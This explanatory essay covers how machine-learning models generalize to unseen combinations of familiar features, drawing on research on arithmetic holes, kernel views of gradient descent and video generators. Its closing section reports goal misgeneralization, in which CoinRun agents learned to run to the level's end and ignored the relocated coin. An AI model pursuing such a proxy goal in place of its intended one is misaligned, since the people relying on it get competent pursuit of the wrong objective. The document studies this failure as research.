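# How models handle unseen combinations of familiar features

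## What an unseen combination of familiar features is

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label, a reply or a motor command. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs match a collection of worked examples as closely as possible. Generalization is how the trained model handles inputs that were not in the collection.

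A feature is a property of an input that can take several values, such as the colour of an object, the load on a vehicle or the first number in a sum. An unseen combination is an input whose feature values each occurred in training, but never together. For example, a red circle is an unseen combination for a model trained only on red squares and blue circles.

In an invented example used for most of what follows, an engineer trains a delivery cart's controller on three situations. The cart should drive at 10 km/h on a dry floor with no load, 6 km/h on a dry floor with a load, and 5 km/h on a wet floor with no load. The engineer never trains the controller on a wet floor with a load.

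| | Empty | Loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 10 km/h | 6 km/h |
| Wet floor | 5 km/h | no training data |

Every row and every column of this grid contains a trained speed, and one cell is blank. The filled cells are the familiar cases.

Formally, let p be the distribution of the training data, X the state of the floor and Y the load. In the notation of *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), the blank cell satisfies p(X = wet) > 0 and p(Y = loaded) > 0, but p(X = wet, Y = loaded) = 0. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) define a version for any number of features, which they call "compositional shift". The test data must contain some combination absent from training, but every feature value in the test data must appear in training. Features must also produce inputs in the same way in training and at test time, so that a wet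 floor looks the same in both. Their running example is a set of bird photographs with the same grid structure as the cart example. The training data show waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water, and the test adds waterbirds on land.

Real datasets normally lack some combinations of features, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than anyone can collect examples. CelebA, a standard collection of face photographs, labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which makes 2^40 possible combinations. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) puts the number of samples needed to span them at over a trillion. The coverage of a training set (which combinations it contains, and how many of the possible ones) is therefore partial once there are more than a handful of features.

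With three or more features, a combination can be new even though every pair of features in it is familiar. Suppose the cart also works by day and by night. If it has driven wet and loaded by day, wet and empty by night, and dry and loaded by night, then driving wet and loaded by night is such a combination. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, separate this case from one in which the pairs themselves are new. They train a small network on Sudoku-like puzzles with varying sets of extra rules. In one test the set of rules is new, but its pairs may all have occurred in training. For a stricter test, they divide the rules into two groups and remove every training puzzle that mixes the groups, so the test puzzles contain pairs of rules that never occurred together. The cart's blank cell is likewise a pair of features that never occurred together.

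When features are continuous, an unseen combination is a region of values rather than a single blank cell, and it is usually rare in the training data rather than absent. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a benchmark for world models, which predict how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. In Push-T, one of the base tasks, an agent pushes a block to a target, so in the recorded data an agent far from the block is nearly always moving towards it. In the matching test task, Avoid-T, the agent must keep away from the block. The positions and movements are both familiar, but the pairing is rare. To make sure of this, the benchmark checks each feature separately (every test value must lie inside the range of the reference data, among other conditions) and then estimates how much the full combinations overlap with the training data.

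### Other kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out-of-distribution" is the general term for an input unlike the training data, and unseen combinations are one kind. A crate three times heavier than any in training would put the cart outside the trained range of a single feature. A colour that never occurred in training is a similar case, and *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls a new feature value "unseen data shift". A dead floor sensor is a different case, because the input then carries no usable information about the floor.

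In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated moving objects and treated new combinations as a case between familiar and fully out-of-distribution inputs. To test combinations, they drew four objects at a time from a set of eight, which gives 70 selections, and trained on 60 of them. Scaling up the training data cut the share of physically implausible videos on the other ten from 67% to 10%. When they tested single moving or colliding balls at sizes and speeds outside the trained range, neither more data nor larger models reduced the error. The tasks and measures differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the two kinds of novelty may not have the same explanation.

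Maxime Riché makes a finer division in a note on the forum LessWrong, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*. He wrote it no earlier than 2023, the year of the one paper it cites. He lists five regimes:

- The input holds no information that the model can extract. The model may then drift towards its baseline behaviour.
- The information is there but extreme, beyond any value in training. The model may go on behaving as it does at the edge of the trained range.
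- The input mixes feature values that never occurred together, though none of them is unfamiliar by itself. Riché calls this "Inner OOD", and it is the unseen combination.
- The input is so far from training, or so cleverly chosen by an adversary, that whatever habits served in the other regimes break down.
- The input is unlike the data of fine-tuning (a later, usually smaller round of training) but still like the data of the original training. The model then falls back on what it learned first.

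For the inner regime, he conjectures that models may learn to "use a (mixed) policy composed of closest ID behaviors". ID stands for in-distribution, and a policy is a mapping from situations to actions or replies. If so, the cart's controller would respond to a wet floor and a load together with some mixture of what it does in the most similar situations from training.

This is a guess, and Riché presents it as one, with "speculations" in his title and "may" in the sentence itself. He cites a paper that supports the no-information regime but cites nothing for the inner regime. He also doesn't specify whether a mixed policy is an average, meaning one speed between the familiar speeds, or a lottery that produces one familiar speed on some runs and another on others. The two have the same mean over many runs but look quite different on any single run. "Closest" also has no meaning until someone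 specifies how to measure closeness.

### Why three answers do not fix the fourth

A well-trained model can get the blank cell wrong even if its training data covers both wet floors and loads. Usually, a loss function assigns a number to each error, and training minimizes the average loss over the training data. A combination that never occurs in that data contributes nothing to the average, so training doesn't directly penalize errors on it.

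The cart makes this easy to see. Let w be 1 for a wet floor and 0 for a dry one, and let l be 1 for a loaded cart and 0 for an empty one. Consider the family of functions

speed = 10 − 5w − 4l + c·w·l

where c can be any number. In all three familiar cases either w or l is zero, so the last term vanishes and the formula gives exactly the trained speeds. The loss is zero whatever c is. In the blank cell w and l are both 1, and c enters the answer in full. Any speed at all for the wet, loaded cart is therefore compatible with a perfect score in training.

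The term c·w·l is an interaction, which is the difference between the effect of two feature values together and the sum of their separate effects. If c is positive, a load slows the cart less on a wet floor than on a dry one, perhaps because the weight improves its grip. If c is negative, a load slows it more on a wet floor, perhaps because a heavy cart is harder to stop there. Both explanations are plausible. Setting c to zero is also an assumption, namely that a load slows the cart equally on wet and dry floors.

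Statisticians studied this problem long before neural networks became common. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the political scientists King and Zeng examined how far two models that fit the available data about equally well can disagree at a point where there are no data. They note that without assumptions about the true function, the data provide no information about unobserved points except in special cases. Under the mild assumption that each model's output has a maximum rate of change, they prove that the gap between the two predictions is at most the sum of the two maximum rates times the distance from the data. This bound limits the disagreement but doesn't show which prediction is better. Choosing between the models more carefully doesn't help either, because there is no evidence at the new point on which to base the choice. Nam and colleagues likewise observe that,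 in learned world models, predictors that agree on every trained combination may disagree on new ones.

So the fourth answer has to come from the learner rather than the data. It depends on the model's architecture, the training procedure, and whatever the model learned earlier. The learner's tendency to settle on some of the functions that fit the data rather than others is usually called inductive bias.

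*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) shows that two networks can fit their training images almost equally well and still differ greatly on unseen combinations. The networks learned to draw images of two simple shapes from a list of the shapes' properties. In training, one of the two shapes always kept a fixed base form while the other varied, so the training images filled only one row and one column of a large grid of combinations. An ordinary network fitted these images well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always giving the average image), but its R² over the whole grid was −0.50. A second network, built to handle each shape separately and then combine the two, trained on the same row and column and scored 0.95 over the whole grid.

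A learner's bias includes which inputs it treats as alike. A similarity function, or kernel, assigns a number to how alike two inputs are. King and Zeng, for example, use a simple distance measure from the statistician John Gower, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. By this measure, the wet, loaded cart is at distance 1/2 from both the wet, empty cart and the dry, loaded cart, because it differs from each in one of two features. Its distance from the dry, empty cart is 1. Subtracting these distances from 1 gives similarities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the first two carts tie for closest. But a person chose that measure, and a trained network may not use the same one. If the network's internal representation separates wet from dry more sharply than loaded from empty, the wet, empty cart is closest.

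### Why "interpolation" is ambiguous

The floor and the load are each within the range covered in training, so the blank cell could be called a case of interpolation, depending on the definition.

A common definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation if it lies inside this hull or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and reports in a footnote finding no earlier definition in the machine-learning literature.

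With w on one axis and l on the other, the cart's familiar cases lie at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and their hull is the triangle with those corners. At the corners, w + l equals 0, 1 and 1, so no weighted average of them can have a sum above 1. The blank cell, at (1,1), has a sum of 2, so it lies outside the triangle even though it is within the range of each feature.

The fourth corner, (1,1), equals (0,1) plus (1,0) minus (0,0). Reaching it from the other three corners therefore requires a negative weight, which an average doesn't have. Mahajan and colleagues do the same for the bird photographs, with weights +1, −1 and +1. This concerns only the input's position, though, and a model can still average the trained speeds for an input outside the triangle.

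Like the cart, any unseen combination of two-valued features lies outside the hull of the seen ones, even when it is the only combination missing. This is because, as Balestriero and colleagues point out, every corner of a hypercube lies outside the hull of the other corners. Their main claim is that in data with more than about a hundred dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, whatever its features are. If extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, then practically everything a modern network does is extrapolation, and the term no longer distinguishes unseen combinations from other new inputs.

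Other researchers define interpolation and extrapolation differently. Wiedemer and colleagues use both words only for unseen values of a single feature. If the cart had trained with loads of 10 and 30 kg, a 20 kg load would be interpolation and a 50 kg load extrapolation, and the blank cell would be neither. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) calls the unseen combination extrapolation. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes one held-out region of the data as "extrapolation in pixel space and interpolation in generative factor space", so the label depends on which coordinates are used.

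The hull of the training data can also be computed from a network's internal representations, but the evidence conflicts on how many test samples fall inside it. Using 30 randomly chosen dimensions of a trained image network's internal representation, Balestriero and colleagues found at most 14% of test images inside the hull on any of three datasets. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found most test samples inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He also found that measures of proximity to the training data track accuracy better than hull membership does.

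Riché's illustration of the inner regime, an input "located between two populated planes", has the same ambiguity. If the planes stand for two trained values of one feature, a point between them has a value that never occurred, which is a gap in a single feature. The cart fits his definition, in which every value is familiar and only the mix is new, but at least in the coordinates of floor and load, it does not lie between known cases as the illustration requires.

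## The view that models copy or blend the nearest familiar cases

The mixture of closest behaviours that Riché conjectures in *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* is easiest to make precise as a similarity-weighted average. Give each familiar case i a weight wᵢ, zero or positive, which is larger the more the case resembles the new input, and let yᵢ be the output trained for that case. Then

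output = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

with both sums running over all the familiar cases. (These weights have nothing to do with the w that stood for a wet floor.) Copying is the limiting case, in which a single neighbour has all the weight.

For the wet, loaded cart, the two nearest cases are the wet, empty cart at 5 km/h and the dry, loaded cart at 6 km/h. If every mismatched feature counts the same and only these two have any weight, the answer is 5.5 km/h. A more gradual similarity function also gives some weight to the dry, empty cart at 10 km/h. Suppose the weight is e⁻¹ (about 0.37) for one mismatch and e⁻² (about 0.14) for two. Then

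(0.37·5 + 0.37·6 + 0.14·10) / (0.37 + 0.37 + 0.14) ≈ 6.2 km/h

which is faster than the cart drives with either hazard alone. The mismatches needn't count equally, though. If a mismatch in the floor multiplies the weight by e⁻³ and a mismatch in the load only by e⁻¹, the answer is about 5.3, which is nearly a copy of the wet, empty cart.

A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest trained outputs, so a blending controller always sets a speed between 5 and 10 km/h. If the safe speed for a wet, loaded cart is 2 km/h, no choice of weights will produce it.

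The first argument for the conjecture is that blending assumes only that similar situations call for similar behaviour. The model doesn't need to work out how floors and loads combine. Its errors are also limited, since every speed a blend can produce lies within the range the engineer approved. Blending would also do well on most ordinary tests, where a new input nearly always resembles some training examples, so good test scores are not evidence against the conjecture.

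Averaging makes little sense for some outputs. If a cart passes a pillar on the left in one familiar case and on the right in another, averaging the two paths would steer it into the pillar, while picking one at random would be safe. Language models are closer to picking at random, because they produce text by sampling from probabilities. If a model averages the probabilities of two familiar answers, it will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other (or a jumble of both), but rarely anything halfway between.

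### Removing a block of sums from the training data

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) reported the main direct experiment in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They call a model's reasoning "case-based" if the model fails when similar examples are removed from its training data, and "rule-based" if removing them makes little difference. They use both terms to describe behaviour only, and explicitly don't claim that a model looks up stored cases as a database would.

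They fine-tuned language models on five arithmetic tasks. Three are forms of addition: ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99, the same sums in base 9, and modular addition, where the count restarts from zero at 113. The fourth is computing a + 2b + 3, and the fifth is a word problem about finding the number of rabbits and chickens from their total heads and legs.

For ordinary addition, the possible questions form a grid of 10,000 pairs. In a method they call leave-square-out, Hu and colleagues removed a square of 441 pairs from the middle, covering every sum of two numbers from 40 to 60, and trained on the rest. Every number in the square still appeared in training as part of other pairs. For example, the training data could include 47 + 12 and 80 + 48, but not 47 + 48. The square is a block of unseen combinations, like the cart's blank cell but with far more data around it.

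When the models trained on a random 70% of the pairs instead, they reached 100% accuracy on the rest in every task. With the square removed, they trained on more than 95% of the data but did worse. They answered correctly near the edge of the square and failed further in, which left a "hole" in the map of accuracy.

The main runs used the language model GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and the holes also appeared in GPT-2-medium (355 million). They appeared when the removed squares were at random positions with sides from 20 to 40, and when the range of numbers was extended to 500 and the square enlarged in proportion. Accuracy inside the square fell as the square grew, and GPT-2 made no mistakes when the side was 10. Removing a square also makes the numbers in it somewhat rarer in training, so Hu and colleagues repeated examples until all numbers were equally frequent, and the hole remained.

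They then trained the models to write out their working digit by digit before the answer, a format called a scratchpad. For squares with a side of 20 or more, this raised accuracy considerably and changed the shape of the failures from a round hole to triangles. The model could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum involves a carry, so the model must compute 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens place, and every example containing that step was in the square left out of training. This already departs from a simple blend of neighbouring answers, because success depended on whether the model had practised each step, even in separate sums, rather than on whether the whole sum was familiar.

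The paper's results on larger models are less clear than its general conclusion that transformers reason from cases. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, only on base-9 addition. When they trained it from scratch, it got 30.2% of the square right, against 92% on a random split. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version, there was no obvious hole. They suggest that the model may have met base-9 sums in pretraining, that its pretraining happened to suit the task, or that the square wasn't the right set of cases to remove. To make the first explanation less likely, they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, and the hole came back. GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, still got 97.5% of the answers right inside a much larger square covering 18.5% of all pairs, compared with 99.98% on a random split.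 Its few errors did cluster in one region, but distance from the training cases is a poor explanation for 97.5% accuracy so far from them.

Hu and colleagues also studied late generalization, in which a small network trained on modular addition suddenly becomes accurate on held-out sums long after it has fitted the training data. They copied the settings of an earlier study of this effect, with sums modulo 59, and changed only which pairs they held out. Training on a random 80% of the pairs was enough for perfect accuracy. When they instead held out a square block of pairs and trained on the remaining 92% or so, all five runs still got some sums in the square wrong. Accuracy on the square rose after the network had fitted its training data, but stayed well below training accuracy.

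They also studied examples in a prompt rather than in the training data. For each of 14 base-9 sums that GPT-3.5 rarely solved unaided, they supplied ten solved examples, five random and five made by changing a single digit in the original sum's numbers. They measured how much each example helped by deleting examples in every combination within each group. The similar examples helped far more than the random ones.

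Finally, they tried to remove the models' dependence on cases through training. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to recite each line as they applied it. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, while the scratchpad version scored less than 40%. GPT-3.5 stayed above 95% on twelve-digit sums after only 100 training examples. These gains on longer numbers are impressive, but they don't show whether reciting rules helps a model solve problems left out of the middle of the training grid.

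Later researchers have reused the test more than they have challenged it. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025), a paper on a modified language-model architecture, uses the 441-pair square for modular addition and linear regression and cites the holes as a known failure of transformers. The results hardest to reconcile with a general claim about transformers are still the original ones from pretrained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

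### Which wrong answers the models gave

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model copies one familiar case, that it averages several, and that it fails when no familiar case is close. A drop in accuracy on combinations far from any familiar case establishes only the third. The first two concern what the model answers when it is wrong, which accuracy scores don't record.

The shape of the holes counts against the simplest kind of averaging. Suppose a model answered 50 + 50 by averaging the sums of the training pairs around the square, giving closer pairs more weight. The pairs on one side have sums below 100 and those on the opposite side have sums equally far above it, so the average is correctly 100. At 41 + 50, just inside the edge, most of the close training pairs lie on one side and have smaller sums, so the average would usually be too low. Copying fails there too, because the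 nearest pair, 39 + 50, has the answer 89. Both methods predict errors near the edge, and averaging predicts success in the exact middle, roughly the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. A defender of blending can fairly reply that the model may not judge similarity by numerical distance, but the explanation then needs to specify what similarity it does use.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues briefly inspected some of Llama-2-7B's wrong answers to three-digit base-9 sums. The model correctly answered 788 for 400 + 388. The next number after 388 in base 9 is 400, but for 400 + 400 the model answered 500 instead of 800, and for 400 + 401 it answered 501. They take this as a sign that the model relies on closely related cases.

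The numbers don't support that reading very well. The removed square ran from 341 to 516 in base 9, so the closest pair left in training was 340 + 400, with the answer 740. Neither copying that case nor averaging it with its neighbours gives 500. The errors usually came when both numbers began with 4. The square contains every such pair, so the model had never added 4 and 4 in the hundreds place. It got the last two digits right and the first one wrong. This looks more like a missing step, as in the scratchpad triangles, than an answer taken from a nearby case.

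The original square has the same peculiarity. It removes every pair of numbers in the forties and fifties, whereas the square with a side of 10, which gave GPT-2 no trouble, leaves some examples of each pairing of tens digits. So it's hard to tell whether the models failed because they lacked nearby sums or because they lacked particular pairings of digits. Their success near the edge of the larger square suggests that nearness mattered at least somewhat. A fuller record of the wrong answers would help. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in the main runs, enough to show whether a model was alternating between the answers to neighbouring sums, but they report only how many were correct.

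Better evidence for copying comes from image recognition. In *Distributional Generalization*, researchers relabelled 30% of the dogs as cats in a standard set of small photographs, then trained a network on it. The network fitted these labels perfectly and then called roughly 30% of new dogs cats. If it had given the most common label among many similar photographs, it would have labelled nearly all the new dogs correctly. Copying the label of one close example would reproduce the 30%. But the new photographs were ordinary ones rather than unseen combinations, so the result shows only that networks can behave this way. Kang and colleagues, who did inspect the output of their video generators, also describe them as imitating the closest training example.

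### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020) makes a more general argument for the conjecture in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers a new input by comparing it with each of them using a similarity function. If every network is effectively a kernel machine, it seems natural to expect blending when a network is given an unseen combination.

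The derivation rests on how networks learn. In gradient descent, each training step slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so as to reduce the errors on the training examples. Because all inputs share the same parameters, a correction to one example also shifts the answer to every other input. How far it shifts the answer to a new input x depends on whether the same parameters matter for both. To measure this, take the gradient of the output at x (a list of how much each parameter affects that output), take the gradient at the training example xᵢ, and compute their dot product. This is the tangent kernel. The trained model's answer to x is then its answer before training plus all the shifts it received along the way. With infinitely small steps, Domingos writes this as

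y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is the answer of the untrained model and K(x, xᵢ), the path kernel, is the tangent kernel added up over the whole course of training. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss pushed the output for example i upwards, with more weight on the moments when x and xᵢ were most alike.

Domingos concludes from this that a network's parameters are a superposition of its training examples. He thinks this helps explain why networks often seem to replay whole training examples and why they perform worse as an input moves away from the nearest one. He also thinks it casts doubt on the common belief that deep learning discovers new representations of the data.

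The formula, however, is a weighted sum rather than an average. It doesn't divide by the total weight, so the result can fall outside the trained range. Its terms can also be negative, since a dot product can be negative and the coefficients, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, are "not necessarily positive". With squared error as the loss, each example contributes its remaining errors during training rather than its trained output. An example that the model kept overestimating therefore lowers the answer for similar inputs, however high its own target is.

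The cart shows how much difference this makes. Take a linear model with three parameters (a base speed, an effect of a wet floor and an effect of a load), all starting at zero. For a linear model, as Domingos notes, the kernel reduces to the dot product of the inputs. Write each input as a constant 1 followed by the floor and the load:

| Case | Input | Similarity to wet, loaded | Coefficient | Contribution |
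|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, empty | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Dry, loaded | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| Wet, empty | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −5 | −10 |

These are the only coefficients that reproduce all three trained speeds (the length of training affects only the scale, which the coefficients absorb here). The contributions add up to 1 km/h. The model satisfies the theorem exactly and compares the new input with every familiar case, yet its answer is far below 5 km/h, the lowest speed a blend could give. It adds up the separate effects of floor and load, which is a rival explanation to blending.

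Critics have also questioned whether the formula describes a kernel machine. An ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new input, but in this formula they depend on the input x. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) argue that the result is an ensemble of kernel machines with no single similarity function to analyse. They derive an exact version for classifiers trained with the usual loss and steps of realistic size. In a small example with three classes, their model was highly confident even far from every training point, so its similarity function did not depend on distance alone. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it a matter of discussion whether path-kernel models form a wider class than kernel machines.

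Even if the name is right, "similar" has an unusual meaning here. Two inputs are similar if the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way, even if a person would see no resemblance between them. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but close by this measure. The measure also changes during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to training methods used in practice, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Its formulas describe the average result over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. They require smooth networks, so they apply to networks with the common ReLU unit only piece by piece.

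Guo and colleagues favour a memory reading like that of Domingos, in which a network stores information from its training examples and retrieves it by similarity. They also find that such a memory is limited, because training can correct an answer only through parameter directions that some training example also uses. Any part of the answer to a new input that depends on other directions stays as it was before training. The cart's interaction term c·w·l is an example. Since c has no effect on any trained output, gradient descent never changes it. If c starts at zero, the wet, loaded cart drives at 1 km/h, and if c starts at 3, it drives at 4 km/h. Neither speed is a blend of the familiar cases, and the difference between them comes entirely from c's starting value.

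The memory reading seems to explain more on some tasks than on others. Courtois and colleagues found that networks fill gaps perfectly in the simplest problems, where the kernel helps to explain their answers. On a harder problem, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks had limited success and the kernel was of limited use in explaining their answers.

Kernel machines give the clearest reason not to infer blending from a kernel formula, because they compare each new input with every training example and can still apply a general rule. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) describes a procedure that fits a kernel machine, measures which input directions most affect its predictions, rebuilds the similarity function around those directions, and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applies this procedure to modular arithmetic,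 and accuracy on held-out sums goes from near zero to perfect. The machine always answers with a similarity-weighted sum over its training examples, and only the learned similarity changes. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the 2024 paper also proves that such machines come to implement a general algorithm for modular arithmetic, parallel to one researchers had found inside transformers.

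## The view that one familiar feature decides the output

When a wet floor and a load call for different speeds, a controller may follow one feature and ignore the other instead of averaging. If it follows the floor, a loaded cart on a wet floor drives at 5 km/h, the same as an empty one. If it follows the load, the cart drives at 6 km/h. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, since they correspond to c = 4 and c = 5 in the formula 10 − 5w − 4l + c·w·l.

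Such a controller must respond to both features, because it has to slow down for a load on a dry floor, but it gives one priority over the other. If the floor has priority, the load matters only when the floor is dry.

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler design that fills only two of the four cells. Suppose the engineer trains the cart only on a dry floor without a load and on a wet floor with one. The floor and the load then always change together, so either would be enough to predict the speed.

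### Why training can favour one feature

Gradient descent can give unequal effects to two features that predict the output equally well. Say the trained speeds in the two-cell version are 10 km/h (dry, empty) and 2 km/h (wet, loaded). A linear model needs the effects of the floor and the load to add up to −8, and any split fits the data. Suppose the floor sensor has the stronger signal, so that a wet floor enters the model as 2 and a load as 1. Each training step then changes the floor's parameter twice as much as the load's, and the floor's parameter is also multiplied by an input twice as large. If both parameters start at zero, the floor ends up with four times the effect of the load, −6.4 against −1.6.

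This model would drive the wet, empty cart at 3.6 km/h and the dry, loaded cart at 8.4 km/h. If its output were only "slow" or "fast", with the cutoff at 6 km/h, the floor would decide both cases, even though the load still has some effect. So when the output is a choice between categories, a sum that gives one feature much more weight can look like control by that feature alone.

Classifiers are also subject to gradient starvation. Once one feature gives the right answers, little error remains to push the model towards learning the second. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) add in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, a stand-in for the real goal may give more frequent feedback, which makes it easier to learn. There is similar evidence that language models fine-tuned with rewards are more likely to use a feature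 the easier it is to extract from the pretrained model.

### Colour, size, speed and shape in generated videos

Kang and colleagues' video generators, whose scaling results appeared earlier, provide the most striking examples. The researchers obtained those results with PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks. They called each choice of four types a template and made 100,000 videos per training template, varying the objects' sizes and positions. The generators were diffusion transformers, which produce a video by removing noise step by step, and they had to continue each video from its first frame. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

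| Model size (parameters) | Templates in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar templates | Abnormal videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The smallest training set already included every pairing of the eight object types, so unfamiliar pairs can't explain the 67%. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the volume of data. That may well be right, but the number of templates and the number of videos both grew tenfold, so these runs can't separate the two. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because all the models trained for the same number of steps.

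In most of the abnormal videos they inspected, an object disappeared or changed shape. To find out why, they studied much simpler videos of a single object moving at constant speed. They gave the generator three frames, enough to work out the speed.

In one run, the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4 (in the simulator's units) and the test balls at 1 to 2.5. When all the training balls moved from left to right, the generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the training data also included mirror images, a slow ball occasionally reversed direction right after the third frame. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the mirrored videos as the closest match. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to the slowest training ball moving right (a difference of 1.5) than to the slowest one moving left (a difference of 3.5). If the model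 copies its nearest case, nearness must depend on more than velocity.

In another run, the training speeds covered only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. When a ball's speed fell between these ranges, the model tended to shift it towards one of them. This looks more like copying than averaging, though the model mostly got the speed right when the gap between the ranges was smaller. Both runs test new values of a single feature rather than unseen combinations.

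The experiments used the two-cell design to compare features in pairs. In one, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares, and the test videos began with three frames of a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour but immediately changed the shape, turning the red square into a ball and the blue ball into a square. When trained on small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Across the six comparisons, the model consistently favoured colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last.

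These contests used extreme values of size and speed. When Kang and colleagues repeated some of them with continuous ranges, the model usually kept both the size and the speed it had been shown. It also usually kept both colour and size, though size shifted slightly. When colour conflicted with speed, the speed still changed a lot. It did not drift this way in control runs with only red balls, so the conflict between features seems to be the cause. The researchers also replaced the component that compresses the videos with one from another video model, CogVideo, and the features kept the same order of priority in the three contests they reran.

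They attribute the order to how many pixels have to change. Recolouring an object alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. To test this, they replaced the squares with rings, which differ from balls by a large hole in the middle. After training on red balls and blue rings, the model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

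Familiar features also do not always conflict. In one training set, half the videos showed a blue square moving past a stationary red ball, and half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. When both objects moved in the test, the model generated both movements correctly.

### Copying with unequal weights

The single-feature view predicts that a red square will turn into a ball, but so does copying if the familiar cases are red balls and blue squares and a mismatch in colour counts for more than a mismatch in shape. The red balls are then the nearest familiar cases, and a model that copies them will draw a ball. With two features and two familiar cases, the two explanations make the same prediction.

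Pairwise contests can't distinguish a model that adds up mismatches from one that follows a strict order of priority, but tests with more features would. For example, a test video might share its colour with one familiar case and its size, speed and shape with another. A model that adds up mismatches might copy the second case, because three weaker matches can outweigh a stronger one, while a model that puts colour first would copy the first case regardless of the other features.

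The ring experiment supports copying, or at least some comparison based on similarity. Replacing squares with rings shouldn't matter if colour always takes priority, but it should if the model compares whole images. The slight shifts in size also fit a weighted average with very unequal weights better than the idea that colour alone decides the output. For these video generators, the single-feature view is probably best understood as a special case of the blending view, in which one feature dominates the similarity function.

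Another experiment by Kang and colleagues complicates the comparison with arithmetic. They removed squares from the grid of initial speeds for two colliding balls, much as Hu and colleagues removed a square of sums. When training data surrounded the gap, errors inside it were about as small as on familiar speeds. Averaging would also work here, because for given masses the speeds after an elastic collision are linear in the speeds before it. So the models may fail when one feature has to override another but do well when neighbouring cases agree.

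### Agents that ignored the coin

An earlier and better-known example comes from game-playing agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was the only source of reward, but it was always next to the wall at the end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

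They then placed the coin at random. A coin in the middle of a level was an unseen combination for the agent. It still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Success rates alone can be misleading here, because an agent heading for the end of a level often meets the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication named after the game, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

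Langosco and colleagues also tested which substitute for the coin the agent had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience.

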